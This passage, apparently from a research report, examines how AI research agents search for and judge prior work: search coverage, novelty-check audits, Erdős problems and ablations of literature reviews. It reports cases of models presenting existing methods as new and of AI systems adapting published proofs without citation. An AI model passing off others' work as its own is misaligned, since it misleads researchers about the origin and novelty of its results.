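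An agent working for an AI company may be able to search the company's experiment logs and internal reports, while an agent outside has no way to learn that they exist. The same prior-work check can therefore give different answers inside and outside the company. For an agent inside, searching only public papers would leave a serious gap, because it could miss an experiment that a colleague ran the previous week.

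### Safety research outside the journals

AI-safety researchers publish much of their work on laboratory blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The share is hard to estimate because some posts later become papers and others are early notes or arguments without experiments. A prior-work check should find some of these posts. In March 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a forum post to report disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts. Sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and the team said it would give them less priority. An agent planning to build a safety monitor from sparse autoencoders would benefit from reading that post first.

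BRED could not find it or the post on Anthropic's alignment blog about the weak-to-strong project, because its retriever covers only arXiv. Some academic tools have a similar limit by design. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) describes the research tool Elicit as searching only academic sources.

That comparison also shows why a good benchmark score can be misleading here. Prasad, who works for Elicit, tested it against four web search engines on biomedical questions. Elicit found 60.3% of the expected papers in its first 50 results, and the next-best system found 40.3%. The benchmark accepts only academic papers as correct answers, so Prasad restricted the web engines to academic sources to keep the comparison fair. Ignoring forums and blogs therefore doesn't lower a tool's score.

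Forum and blog posts are usually free to read, and a web search can find many of them. An agent doing safety research should therefore search the open web as well as an academic index, and name the main forums and laboratories in some of its queries. It may still be unable to open some free pages, as when the meteorological society's website blocked Claude Code.

### Running several searches

Different AI search tools, and even repeated runs of one tool, return different papers. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, ran 16 audits of four widely available AI tools and compared the results with a librarian's set. Plain-language requests often returned too few papers, with little overlap with the librarian's set. The tools returned more usable records when they wrote structured queries with terms such as AND and OR, but the results still changed from run to run. The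 AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, reports the same instability in Elicit.

An agent can use this variation to find more papers. Li and Zhao's keyword and forced-reading setups each correctly identified 133 of the 540 papers, but only 73 were the same. Together they identified 193, or 36%, compared with 25% for either alone. Each setup ran only once, so some of the difference may be chance, but a second run that differs by chance can still find new papers. A real agent would also have to recognise which of the two answers was right.

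Combining many search tools still leaves large gaps. René Bekkers, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, tested 15 AI search tools on 48 known replications of studies of charitable giving. The best tool, Google Scholar Labs, found about a third of them, Torres (2026) reported on 30 November in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track. Most of the others found fewer than ten, and all 15 together found only half. Longer prompts with explanations and examples did not help.

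| Test | Best single search | Several combined |
|---|---|---|
| Weather articles, Al Kalbani and colleagues | 41% | 56% (five tools) |
| The same articles with a library login | 80% | – |
| Charity replications, Torres on Bekkers | about 33% | about 50% (15 tools) |
| Papers that inspired projects, first 20 results, Kim and colleagues | 48% (51% with a model that may have seen the finished papers) | – |
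| Biomedical papers, first 50 results, Prasad | 60% | – |
| Trials in 29 reviews, World Bank | 85% | 88% (search by meaning and by label) |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The last row's figure is the highest partly because every trial was already in the database.

Extra search tools add less than their separate scores suggest, because they tend to miss the same papers. Together, the five tools in the Spanish-plume test found 57 of the 102 articles. They would have found about 78 if each had missed articles independently of the others. Paywalls, scanned pages and indexes that hold only abstracts stop most tools. The stopping formula given earlier therefore overstates the value of both extra tools and reworded queries.

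A second search should use different sources or a different method from the first, not just different wording. Adding four more tools to Codex raised the number of articles found from 42 to 57, while giving Codex a library login raised it to 82. BRED's six plans vary the wording but all search the same arXiv index, so they all miss any paper it lacks.

Agents can also search by following citations. *ScholarQuest* (2026) traces one search for papers on summarising videos with deep reinforcement learning. An agent called PaperScout found nine of the 11 known papers with its first four keyword searches. It found the last two by following the references and citations of papers it had already found. Two other agents stopped at eight and seven. This is a single case, and most of the 20 tool calls PaperScout needed to find all 11 papers turned up nothing new.

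## How an agent decides that an idea has already been done

After a search returns related papers, a research agent has to judge whether any of them already contains its idea. This is hard because papers may describe the same method in almost entirely different words, or use similar words for methods that differ in an important detail.

### Old ideas in new words

Novelty checks exist because language models sometimes present an existing method as a new one. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language processing to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them for the study, and the other 14 were showcase examples from two earlier projects.

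The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the whole method matches one or two earlier papers, part for part). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. Their replies confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 documents (24%). Another six had unconfirmed scores of 4 or 5, and counting them would raise the share to 36%.

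One document proposed to measure a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had used the same object under its ordinary name, a weighted adjacency matrix, and its authors confirmed the match. Experts in a previous study had rated the document without noticing the overlap, probably because they were asked to score its novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

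Telling experts to expect copying could also lead them to overestimate it. In four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more, and the 24% reflects those corrections. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources.

The 24% figure describes a model from 2024 and is weak evidence about current agents. Newer evidence is thin. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), six experts rated proposals from five more elaborate workflows, including one that used GPT-5.1 and one that used Gemini 3 Pro. Average novelty ranged from 2.17 out of 5, for a workflow that repeatedly criticised its own draft, to 4.17 for the two best. But nobody in this study searched for the proposals' sources, and experts who were not looking for a source had missed the one behind the resonance-graph proposal.

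In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 ideas, starting from the abstracts of 30 recent papers. Claude Opus 4.6 then compared each idea with the eight closest papers in a collection of earlier work, and judged that 837 ideas (28%) had already been carried out in one of those papers. People checked 15 of these judgments and agreed with nine, so the true share may be a good deal lower. It could also be higher, because each collection held at most 400 papers and might have left out a matching one.

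### The AI Scientist's filter

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, turns an idea into a finished paper. Before it runs any experiments, it searches the web and Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. It then discards any idea that too closely resembles existing work, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

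In the first version, the model starts with the idea's title and a two-to-four-sentence description of the experiment. It writes a query, reads the titles and abstracts of up to ten results, and then either decides whether the idea is new or searches again. If it has not decided after ten rounds, the system treats the idea as old and drops it.

Some copies still passed the check for prior work. Gupta and Pruthi's 50 documents included ten showcase papers from The AI Scientist, and three of those papers had confirmed scores of 4 or 5.

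A filter like this can fail because the search misses the source or because the model reads the source and does not recognise the match. To measure each kind of failure, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when it was shown the source alongside, but only 51.3% when it first had to find the source through Semantic Scholar. Most of the failures therefore happened because the search missed the source. Turnitin, the commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, a language model with its own index of 45 million papers, each identified none of the 36 copies they were given.

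### Eight checks on the same proposals

A check that rejected every idea would catch every copy, so a good check must also accept new ideas. Liu and colleagues tested seven existing checks and their own, ClaimNov, on both copies and new ideas. Every check that needed a language model to make the final decision used Sonnet 4.6.

The copies were based on 95 papers from ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. All had appeared after March 2026, later than the model's training cutoff, so they could not have been in its training data. Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each paper as a proposal in four ways, producing 380 copies. The mildest version only changed "we did" to "we propose", and the most severe reorganised the paper so that a hurried reader would take it for unrelated work. Each check included a copy, its source paper and up to 19 similar older papers.

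New ideas are harder to collect because nobody can be certain that an idea is new, so the researchers checked what was published later. From the 3,000 generated ideas, they selected those with at least one contribution that appeared in a paper published after March 2026 and none that appeared in the earlier collection. They used 400 of the 407 that qualified. Rejecting one of these counts as a false alarm, because an agent that obeyed the check would have dropped a contribution that other researchers later published.

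| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Copies still rejected after removing the source | False alarms (400 new ideas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si et al. | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

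In a 2024 project on generating research ideas, Chenglei Si and colleagues used a check in which a model compares a proposal with five papers, one at a time. The check rejects the proposal if the model finds that any one of the papers has the same problem and approach. If the model wrongly found a match in 10% of comparisons, and the errors were independent, the check would reject 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of new ideas.

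In Gupta and Pruthi's study, the same check removed only about 1% of proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the decisions in that study, but the proposals and the papers it compared them with were also different, so the change of model may explain only part of the gap. Developers who put a new model into an old check should still test the check again, because it may have become much stricter or much more lenient.

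CoI-Agent raises few false alarms because it rejects only ideas that are nearly identical to a paper it has found. ARC, which compares keywords and titles without a language model, caught about 90% of the copies that differed from the original only in voice and none of the others. ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second version of The AI Scientist do not normally give a pass or fail, so their results depend partly on choices by Liu and colleagues. With the best possible threshold, ScholarEval would have caught 359 copies and raised false alarms on 29.5% of new ideas.

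For the third column, the researchers removed the source paper and ran the check again on the same copy. Nothing available to the check now contained the idea, so it should have accepted the proposal. Si and colleagues' check still rejected 359 of the 380. It had identified the right source almost every time when the source was available, but its verdict hardly depended on the source being there. Without this test, its perfect score on the copies would have looked like a success.

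False alarms matter more when most ideas are new. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 ideas have already been done. The filter in the first AI Scientist would reject all 20, along with about 41 of the 80 new ones, so two-thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. CoI-Agent would reject about 19 of the old ideas and three of the new ones.

A false alarm is also one way searching can mislead an agent. In the earlier example of a $3,000 project, searching stopped being worthwhile when the chance of being misled rose above about 12%. If one idea in five is old, an agent that always follows its novelty check reaches that point at a false-alarm rate of about 15%. This assumes that dropping a new idea is as bad as wasting the project. An agent with many other good ideas loses much less by dropping one, so it can use a stricter check.

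### How well the audit reflects real use

In practice an agent has to find the source among millions of papers, but in these tests it was one of only 20. When Liu and colleagues repeated part of the test with about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 most heavily disguised copies, down from 35. CoI-Agent caught 35 of the same 40 in the larger collection, though it also rejected more of them after the source was removed. The difference between the two systems was also not statistically significant in the main test, once the researchers accounted for many proposals coming from the same paper.

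Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the copies and the new ideas, then judged them. Models can favour their own writing, so it might have been too generous to the new ideas. Two judge models from other companies caught fewer copies, but ClaimNov's method still reduced their false alarms.

The labels are a bigger problem. People compared 45 of the supposedly new ideas with the 20 closest earlier papers and confirmed only 28 as new. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that about 60% of the 400 were new. Many of the recorded false alarms may therefore have been correct rejections. The first AI Scientist's filter rejected 11 of the 28 confirmed ideas, or 39%. That is lower than its official rate of 51.8%, but still far too high for a filter that discards whatever it rejects. These figures are rough as well, because only one person judged each idea and experts often disagree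 about novelty.

### Judging one claim at a time

Most good papers contain something old, such as a standard dataset used with a new training method. ClaimNov therefore breaks a proposal into separate claims before comparing it with earlier work.

A small language model extracts one to four claims and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result. ClaimNov has already done the same for the abstracts of the earlier papers. For each new claim, it uses embeddings to find the closest earlier claims with the same label, taking at most one from each paper. The small model then rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (covers all of its substance).

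ClaimNov converts each rating to a number e between 0 and 1 by subtracting one and dividing by four. It sorts these numbers from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average, in which each match counts half as much as the one before:

coverage = (e₁ + 0.5·e₂ + 0.25·e₃ + …) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …)

novelty = 1 − coverage

Suppose a claim has three matches, rated 5, 3 and 2. These ratings rescale to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The coverage is (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625) / 1.75 = 0.75, so the claim's novelty is 1 - 0.75 = 0.25.

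The formula can make an old claim look newer than it is. ClaimNov usually looks for at least ten matches. If one earlier paper covers the claim completely and the other nine are unrelated, the coverage is only about 0.5, so the claim looks half new. Liu and colleagues found no good way to turn the score into a pass or fail.

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 the claims, their matches, the ratings and the abstracts, and had it decide whether any single paper addresses the same core problem with the same core approach. In one case, a disguised reinforcement-learning paper had four claims, and its source scored 4 out of 5 on three of them. The model rejected the proposal and named the source. When the researchers removed the source, the proposal passed.

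When the same model read only the closest abstracts, without the list of claims, false alarms rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. The researchers also tried a rule that rejected a proposal whenever an earlier paper had established one of its central claims. That rule caught every copy but also rejected 56.8% of the new ideas.

Another test worked one contribution from an existing paper into each of 100 of the new ideas, which should still have been kept. ClaimNov kept 91, CoI-Agent 76, the first AI Scientist's filter 18, and Si and colleagues' check none. ClaimNov was much worse at finding the source of the borrowed contribution, ranking the right paper first for only 25 of the 100 ideas, while a standard keyword search did so for 74. An agent that needs to credit the borrowed contribution, or reuse its code, would do better to run both ClaimNov and a keyword search.

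ClaimNov's main weakness is in judging ideas that nobody deliberately disguised. It rejected 18% of 407 ideas that Opus 4.6 had matched to an existing paper, while Sonnet 4.6, given only the closest abstracts, rejected 55%. Some of the matches were wrong, so a perfect check would not have rejected every idea. But people had confirmed that nine of the ideas were already done, and a slightly simpler version of ClaimNov rejected only one of those, while Sonnet rejected seven. Sonnet also rejected three of six ideas that people considered new.

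Nine ideas are too few for a firm conclusion, but they resemble what research agents produce more closely than rewritten conference papers do. ClaimNov's 97% catch rate is best read as its score on full copies. It may often miss an old idea that an agent arrived at by itself and described in its own way.

These checks cost so little that price is not a reason to choose one over another. In a small trial with collections of about 180 papers, ClaimNov cost about nine cents per accepted idea and CoI-Agent about five. An agent planning a $3,000 project could run both and look more closely whenever they disagree.

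### The Erdős problems

Mathematics provides a ready-made test. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a huge number of unsolved problems. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, began collecting them on a website in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. By the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them as open.

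That label was not reliable. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that the solutions are scattered across the literature, and that mathematicians have wasted effort on problems others had already solved. With GPT-5's help, the two found published solutions to ten problems that the site did not mark as solved, and partial progress on ten more. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding existing work.

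Other systems tried to prove the open problems themselves, and some of their proofs turned out to repeat earlier work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of problem 397. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, including problem 397, which had already appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

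Problem 728 was the first widely recognised exception. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), KoishiChan, a forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, looked for one and found nothing. The paper adds that an earlier solution could still exist, since no search can rule it out. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs, and that in most previous cases a solution had later turned up in the literature.

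Tao also started a public wiki that records AI contributions to these problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts its entries as of 30 June 2026. Thirty-seven contributions built on comparable work that people already knew about. Another 81 had no known precedent at first, but people later found comparable literature for 24 of them (30%). These figures exclude entries with significant human involvement and use the lower of the two counts given for each category.

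This share could rise if people find earlier work behind some of the remaining 57. It is also not a general error rate for AI mathematics, because the contributors chose which problems to try and which results to report. A more systematic project had a higher proportion of old solutions. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked on 700 of the problems, and the team classed 13 as resolved. The agent produced apparently new solutions to five of these, while the other eight already had solutions in the literature.

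All of these problems came from a list that mathematicians maintain to show which problems are open. An agent that checked only the list would often have wrongly concluded that nobody had solved its problem. Prior work is probably harder to find in machine learning, because two papers may describe the same training trick in quite different terms, while a theorem has a precise statement that people can compare.

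### New results that rest on old work

A result can be new even though much of the work behind it is old. In late 2026, a committee of five experts examined OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory, and the submission passed their tests. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited".

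They do not name the earlier work in their statement, so readers can't tell from it how much the proof relies on other people's work. They also do not accuse OpenAI of proving something that was already known. An agent that checked only whether anyone had already proved the theorem would have correctly found that no one had, and missed the problem. It would have been more likely to find the problem by checking each step of the argument against earlier papers.

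A proof checker such as Lean cannot determine whether an idea has already been done, because it verifies only that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes First Proof, a project in which eleven mathematicians set AI systems a collection of unpublished research problems. In several cases in the second round, a system solved its problem by adapting a published proof line by line, down to the notation, without citing it. *Beyond Correctness* also rejects calling a theorem new because Lean's main library lacks it. The library leaves out a great deal of published mathematics, as well as countless trivial facts that nobody has bothered to add.

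Missing credit also came up after OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood writes that the AI's paper does not properly refer to closely related ideas in the literature.

A better search before writing a paper could catch prior work that has been published. It would not have settled the dispute over OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the dispute concerns unpublished research by outside mathematicians.

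### Repeating known work on purpose

Sometimes an agent should repeat work that somebody else has already done. Before testing a change to a training method, it needs to check that its own code can reproduce the method's usual result. Otherwise, a different score could come from either the change or a bug. In one of its two modes, The AI Scientist receives code that reproduces a training run of a popular algorithm, and it builds its experiments on that code.

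An agent may also need to find out whether a published result is true, or whether it holds on a different model. One of the best methods from the weak-to-strong project, for example, did not carry over to a production model. Suppose an agent plans a $30,000 project that depends on a result with a 10% chance of failing in the new setting (both figures are invented). A reliable replication would save $3,000 on average by preventing the project when the result fails, so a $1,000 replication would be worth doing.

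Repeating a result becomes less useful as more people confirm it. If three groups have already reproduced it on similar models, a fourth attempt will probably teach the agent very little. An agent planning a replication should therefore still search for earlier replications and their outcomes. A failed replication would be especially useful to find, though it may not have been published.

Most of the checks in Liu and colleagues' audit would hinder deliberate replication. ClaimNov's final judge is told to reject ideas that address the same problem with the same approach as an earlier paper, as a replication does. Google's AI Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses, avoids this problem by recording whether the user's goal calls for novelty before it reviews an idea. Other agents could avoid it by stating in their plans that the repetition is deliberate and naming the result they intend to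 test.

Accidental repetition is less valuable than deliberate repetition, even when it produces the right answer. When two research groups reach the same result without knowing of each other, each provides some independent evidence for it. But a language model that proposes a published method may have read the paper in training, as the borrowed proofs in First Proof suggest. If so, its proposal is no evidence that the method works. Only the new experiment can provide that evidence, and the agent can compare its results with the original ones only if it knows the original paper exists.

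## How often reading first changes the plan, and whether it helps

An agent can find a relevant paper and still run the experiment it had planned. The plan-change rate is the share of plans that an agent materially alters after checking prior work. A change is material if it affects what the agent will run or what result it would accept as a success, so adding a citation does not count.

### Counting changed plans

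Some changes matter much more than others. After reading prior work, an agent may drop its plan, switch to a different method or question, adjust a detail such as the learning rate or the baseline, or change nothing. SkyPilot's agent, for example, dropped an idea from a fork of llama.cpp after seeing that the main project already included it.

A language model may also revise a plan simply because someone asks it to look again, so a raw count exaggerates the effect of a search. The count needs a control group: copies of the same plans, which the agent reconsiders for about as long but without searching. Suppose 40 of 100 plans change after a search and 25 change after reconsideration alone. Only 15 percentage points then belong to the search. An invented breakdown shows why the type of change matters too:

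| Outcome | After a search | After reconsideration alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| Redirected | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Adjusted in detail | 22 | 17 | +5 |
| Unchanged | 60 | 75 | −15 |

Two-thirds of the search's effect was on plans that the agent dropped or redirected. Most of the changes in the first column are small adjustments, but most of those would have happened without the search. With 100 plans in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference is about 2 to 28 points, so a useful study would need several hundred plans.

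A high plan-change rate is not necessarily good. In the earlier example of a $3,000 project, a search had a 12% chance of a useful find and a 5% chance of misleading the agent. Searching before 100 such projects would therefore change about 17 plans, 12 for the better and 5 for the worse. The rate alone would not show which changes helped, so someone would have to run both the old plan and the new one to find out.

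None of the studies described below measured how often reading changed an agent's plan. Most compared agents' results with and without something to read, which can show only whether reading helped on average.

One published example shows how hard it is to tell what caused a change of plan. In *Agentic-Ideation*, Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search the literature and propose research ideas, and printed one of its working traces. The model was trying to correct errors in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. After several searches, it proposed masking and redoing the lowest-confidence regions. It then rejected this draft as too close to an existing method, RePaint, and proposed a version that learns which regions to correct.

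This is a redirected plan. The searches look like the cause, but none of those in the printed trace returned RePaint, so the model may have remembered it while reviewing its draft.

### Adding a paper search to Karpathy's loop

Paper Lantern (2026), a company that makes a paper-search tool for coding agents, tested its product on Karpathy's loop. It ran the loop twice, with 100 five-minute experiments each time, to improve a language model of about 7 million parameters. Both runs used Claude Code, which could search the web. In one run, the agent also queried Paper Lantern's collection of more than two million papers before each new idea. The test therefore compared optional web search with required use of a specialised tool, and it included no run in which the agent couldn't look up prior work.

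The agent with the tool improved the score by 4.05%, and the agent without it by 3.67%. With one run each, a gap that small could easily be luck. Paper Lantern then trained the best configuration from each run for two hours. The configuration from the agent with the tool had a 2.1% lower loss after one hour and a 3.2% lower loss after two.

That difference is more impressive, but it still comes from a single pair of runs. Both agents had chosen their settings based on five-minute runs. Some settings that do well in a short run do badly in a long one, so chance may partly explain which configuration did better in the longer run.

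Paper Lantern reports that the agent tried ideas from 25 papers, although the post lists only 14 cited papers. Neither number is a reliable count of changed plans, because the agent without the tool had some of the same ideas. It also adopted SwiGLU (a type of network layer), tuned the weight decay, halved the batch size and used a simpler form of gradient clipping. The company credits papers for the first agent's versions of these ideas, but reading changed at most the details of how that agent carried them out.

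The company's main example concerns such a detail. A paper advised dividing the learning rate by √2 whenever the batch size is halved. The agent with the tool followed this advice and succeeded. According to the company, the other agent halved the batch and failed because it did not know how to adjust the learning rate. Yet the same post twice lists halving the batch as the other agent's biggest win. Halving the batch may have failed at first and worked later, but the post does not explain the contradiction, so the example is weak evidence for the tool.

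AdaGC, a method of limiting sudden jumps in training published in February 2025, is a better example. It worked on the agent's first try without tuning. Two other published techniques did not suit the model. The techniques listed for each agent helped at the same rate, 12 of 14 for the agent with the tool and six of seven for the other, though neither list covers all 100 experiments.

Reading played a larger role in SkyPilot's llama.cpp project, but the project had no control group. After its first four experiments failed, the agent read papers and rival code between later batches of experiments. The session took about three hours and cost $29. Five of the 30-odd experiments ended up in the final code.

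The agent had no successes before the reading and five afterwards, but the reading may not account for the difference. If about one experiment in six succeeds, four in a row will all fail almost half the time (0.83⁴ ≈ 0.48). The agent had also learned from its failures to reduce memory traffic, and it could have found some of the later improvements from that lesson alone. SkyPilot traces only two of the five to studying rival projects and llama.cpp's other versions.

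Code from competing projects was more useful to the agent than arXiv papers. One paper suggested merging a whole block of the model's calculations into a single pass. The agent's attempt at part of this crashed because the operation it used did not support the model's compressed weights. A working version in a similar program already handles many such problems.

The headline result, a 15% increase in the speed of text generation, is also doubtful. The original program produced 41.37 ± 19.24 tokens per second, and the modified one produced 47.62. If 19.24 is the standard deviation of the five repetitions, the uncertainty in the average is about 8.6 tokens per second, more than the gain of 6.25. SkyPilot advises trusting only results whose standard deviation is below 2% of the average, and here it would be 47%.

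A separate comparison, with a feature called flash attention turned off, was much less noisy. In it, three of the five changes together made text generation 0.9% faster and prompt processing 2.5% faster. Without flash attention, the original program produced 48.90 tokens per second, slightly more than the improved program did with it. SkyPilot is confident that the gains are real but warns against relying on the exact percentages.

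### Taking the reading away

The most relevant evidence for AI-safety research is an experiment that removed the literature review from a working system. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train small open models to behave better in ten areas, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

Before the research agents proposed anything, four "librarian" agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey. One covered general safety training, another covered methods for the particular failure, a third covered the failure's causes and measurement, and the fourth covered recent related work. Their entries were more useful than ordinary summaries because each explained when a method should or should not help and gave a recipe with the settings needed to reproduce it.

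Five research agents then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the others' results, searched the web again, ranked a few candidate methods and tested its first choice with about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It combined the benchmark results into a total that was zero if the score on any benchmark failed to improve.

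The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and tested it on sycophancy:

| Part removed | Gap closed with it | Gap closed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | 29.4% | 20.7% |
| Forum for sharing results | 23.3% | 17.1% |
| Internet access | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

The score fell by almost a third without the review. This result is better evidence than an opinion about a plan, because the agents carried out their plans and a separate program scored the models. But each condition had only one run. The two starting scores, 29.4% and 23.3%, also differ by about as much as the forum appeared to contribute. If they came from the same setup, chance could explain the forum's effect and much of the review's.

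Agents without internet access presumably still had the survey, so the internet result does not contradict the first row. One careful survey at the start may therefore provide most of the benefit of searching before every experiment. This fits the earlier calculation for SkyPilot's 910 runs, in which a search was worthwhile once per session but not once per run.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether advice from people would help. They started 30 runs from ideas collected from 28 researchers with experience in technical AI safety. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. All 60 runs included the literature review, which may already have covered what the researchers would have suggested. A run can also test well over a hundred methods, so the agents have many chances to recover from a poor start.

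Before training a model, each agent in the system writes a short paper describing its method, and the system locks the paper so that the agent cannot rewrite its reasoning after seeing the result. If the system also locked a version written before the agent read the survey, researchers could compare the two versions to measure how often reading changes the plan, and run both to see whether the change helps.

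In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with more tasks, asking their proof-writing system to prove 51 results from 24 published papers in applied mathematics. They ran the system without web access, then with only titles, abstracts and basic details of papers released before a cutoff date, and finally with the live web. A language model scored the proofs out of 100 against a hidden list of necessary steps.

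| What the system could read | Proof score | Complete proofs (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the web | 70.28 | 18 |
| Older abstracts | 75.16 | 20 |
| The live web | 80.82 | 29 |

Abstracts improved the average score but added only two complete proofs, which could be due to chance. The choice of system mattered more. With the same abstracts, the best rival system scored 68.05, less than PACE scored without web access.

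Access to the live web added nine more complete proofs, but Miao and colleagues warn that the system could have found the published solutions there. The live-web score is therefore poor evidence that reading improves an agent's own mathematics. In real research, though, finding a finished proof would be a success for a prior-work check, because the agent could stop working on a problem that was already solved.

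### Learning from other agents' work

Some of the most useful prior work may come from other agents attempting the same task. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) asked agents to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to solve 500 mathematics problems. The agents wrote 40 papers in sequence, and before each one they read five papers from arXiv and five by earlier agents in the same project.

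With the full setup, the model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the agents could read arXiv but not the earlier agents' papers, it levelled off at 73.4–73.8%. Three more runs with the full setup averaged 77.4%, so the higher result was not a single lucky run. All these figures are the best from many attempts on the same 500 problems, which probably exaggerates the gains in both setups.

Both setups included arXiv, so the difference shows the value of the project's own record, not of published literature. That record described the same model, problems and score the next agent would work with, whereas published papers had to be adapted from other models and tasks. The agents clearly used the record, since some of their papers were sequels, such as "Meta-Mirror Prompting 2".

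Anthropic's weak-to-strong project also gave its agents prior work mainly as code. Wen and colleagues supplied helper functions for training and running models, working versions of earlier methods, a tool for scoring results, and ways to share findings and code. They list no paper search tool. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* adds that the agents received background knowledge about training and running models, and that each started with a different, deliberately vague research direction.

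The researchers did not test the agents without this material, so we don't know whether it mattered. They also did not test the effect of a literature review. The agents far surpassed the best human-tuned result without being told to review the literature first, which is a strong counterexample to the claim that every successful project needs such a review. But the baseline code probably spared them much of the reading.

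According to the project's development notes, the agents did much worse when Claude wrote a large set of specific ideas in advance than when they started from vague directions and developed ideas as they worked. Many of the prepared ideas sounded sensible but failed, and committing to them wasted computing time, so a plan that looks well researched can still be a poor one.

The second clue is that agents did best when the project copied all the shared findings into their own workspaces, where they could browse them. Searching a remote database by keyword worked less well because an agent had to know what to search for. These results are preliminary and concern the agents' own findings, but they are consistent with the design of Chen and colleagues' system, in which any agent could read the survey at any time.

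### Plans and ideas that nobody carried out

Running experiments is expensive, so some studies judge the plan instead. In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) took research ideas from 200 papers at the 2025 ICML conference and asked models to turn them into plans. One version used a one-line prompt with section headings. In another, an agent could search arXiv up to five times and read summaries of up to five papers.

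A language model then answered yes-or-no questions about each plan, such as whether it compared several datasets or defined a certain measure. The researchers had drawn these questions from the original paper's plan. The scores below are the average percentage of questions that a plan satisfied.

| Model | One-line prompt | Agent with arXiv tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.0 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.7 | 61.1 |
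| o4-mini | 45.7 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7 | 35.0 |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, gained nothing from searching. GPT-4.1 gained 12.5 points, but reading may not be the main reason. Its score rose most in the section on resources and ethics, by 16.9 points, compared with 13.2 in the literature section. Clearer instructions without search also produced better plans than the one-line prompt, and longer plans tended to satisfy more questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that the agent with tools did no better overall than simpler prompting.

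The researchers suspected poor search results were to blame, because the agents sometimes added irrelevant details from papers they had found. When given up to three carefully chosen papers instead, every model improved, by 0.3% to 9.9%. Models of middling ability gained the most. Reading could therefore help with planning, but the agents were not good enough at choosing what to read.

The test also left out the most valuable changes a search can produce. To prevent cheating, the researchers blocked the original paper and everything that cited it, so no agent could discover that its idea had already been carried out. They also rewarded plans for resembling the original, so an agent that found a better method in the literature and changed its plan to use it could have lost points.

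*Agentic-Ideation* reports a larger benefit from search, but for ideas rather than full plans. Four language models rated the ideas from 1 to 10. Removing the system's search tool lowered the overall score from 6.67 to 5.99 and novelty from 6.74 to 6.03. Feasibility barely changed, from 6.12 to 6.04.

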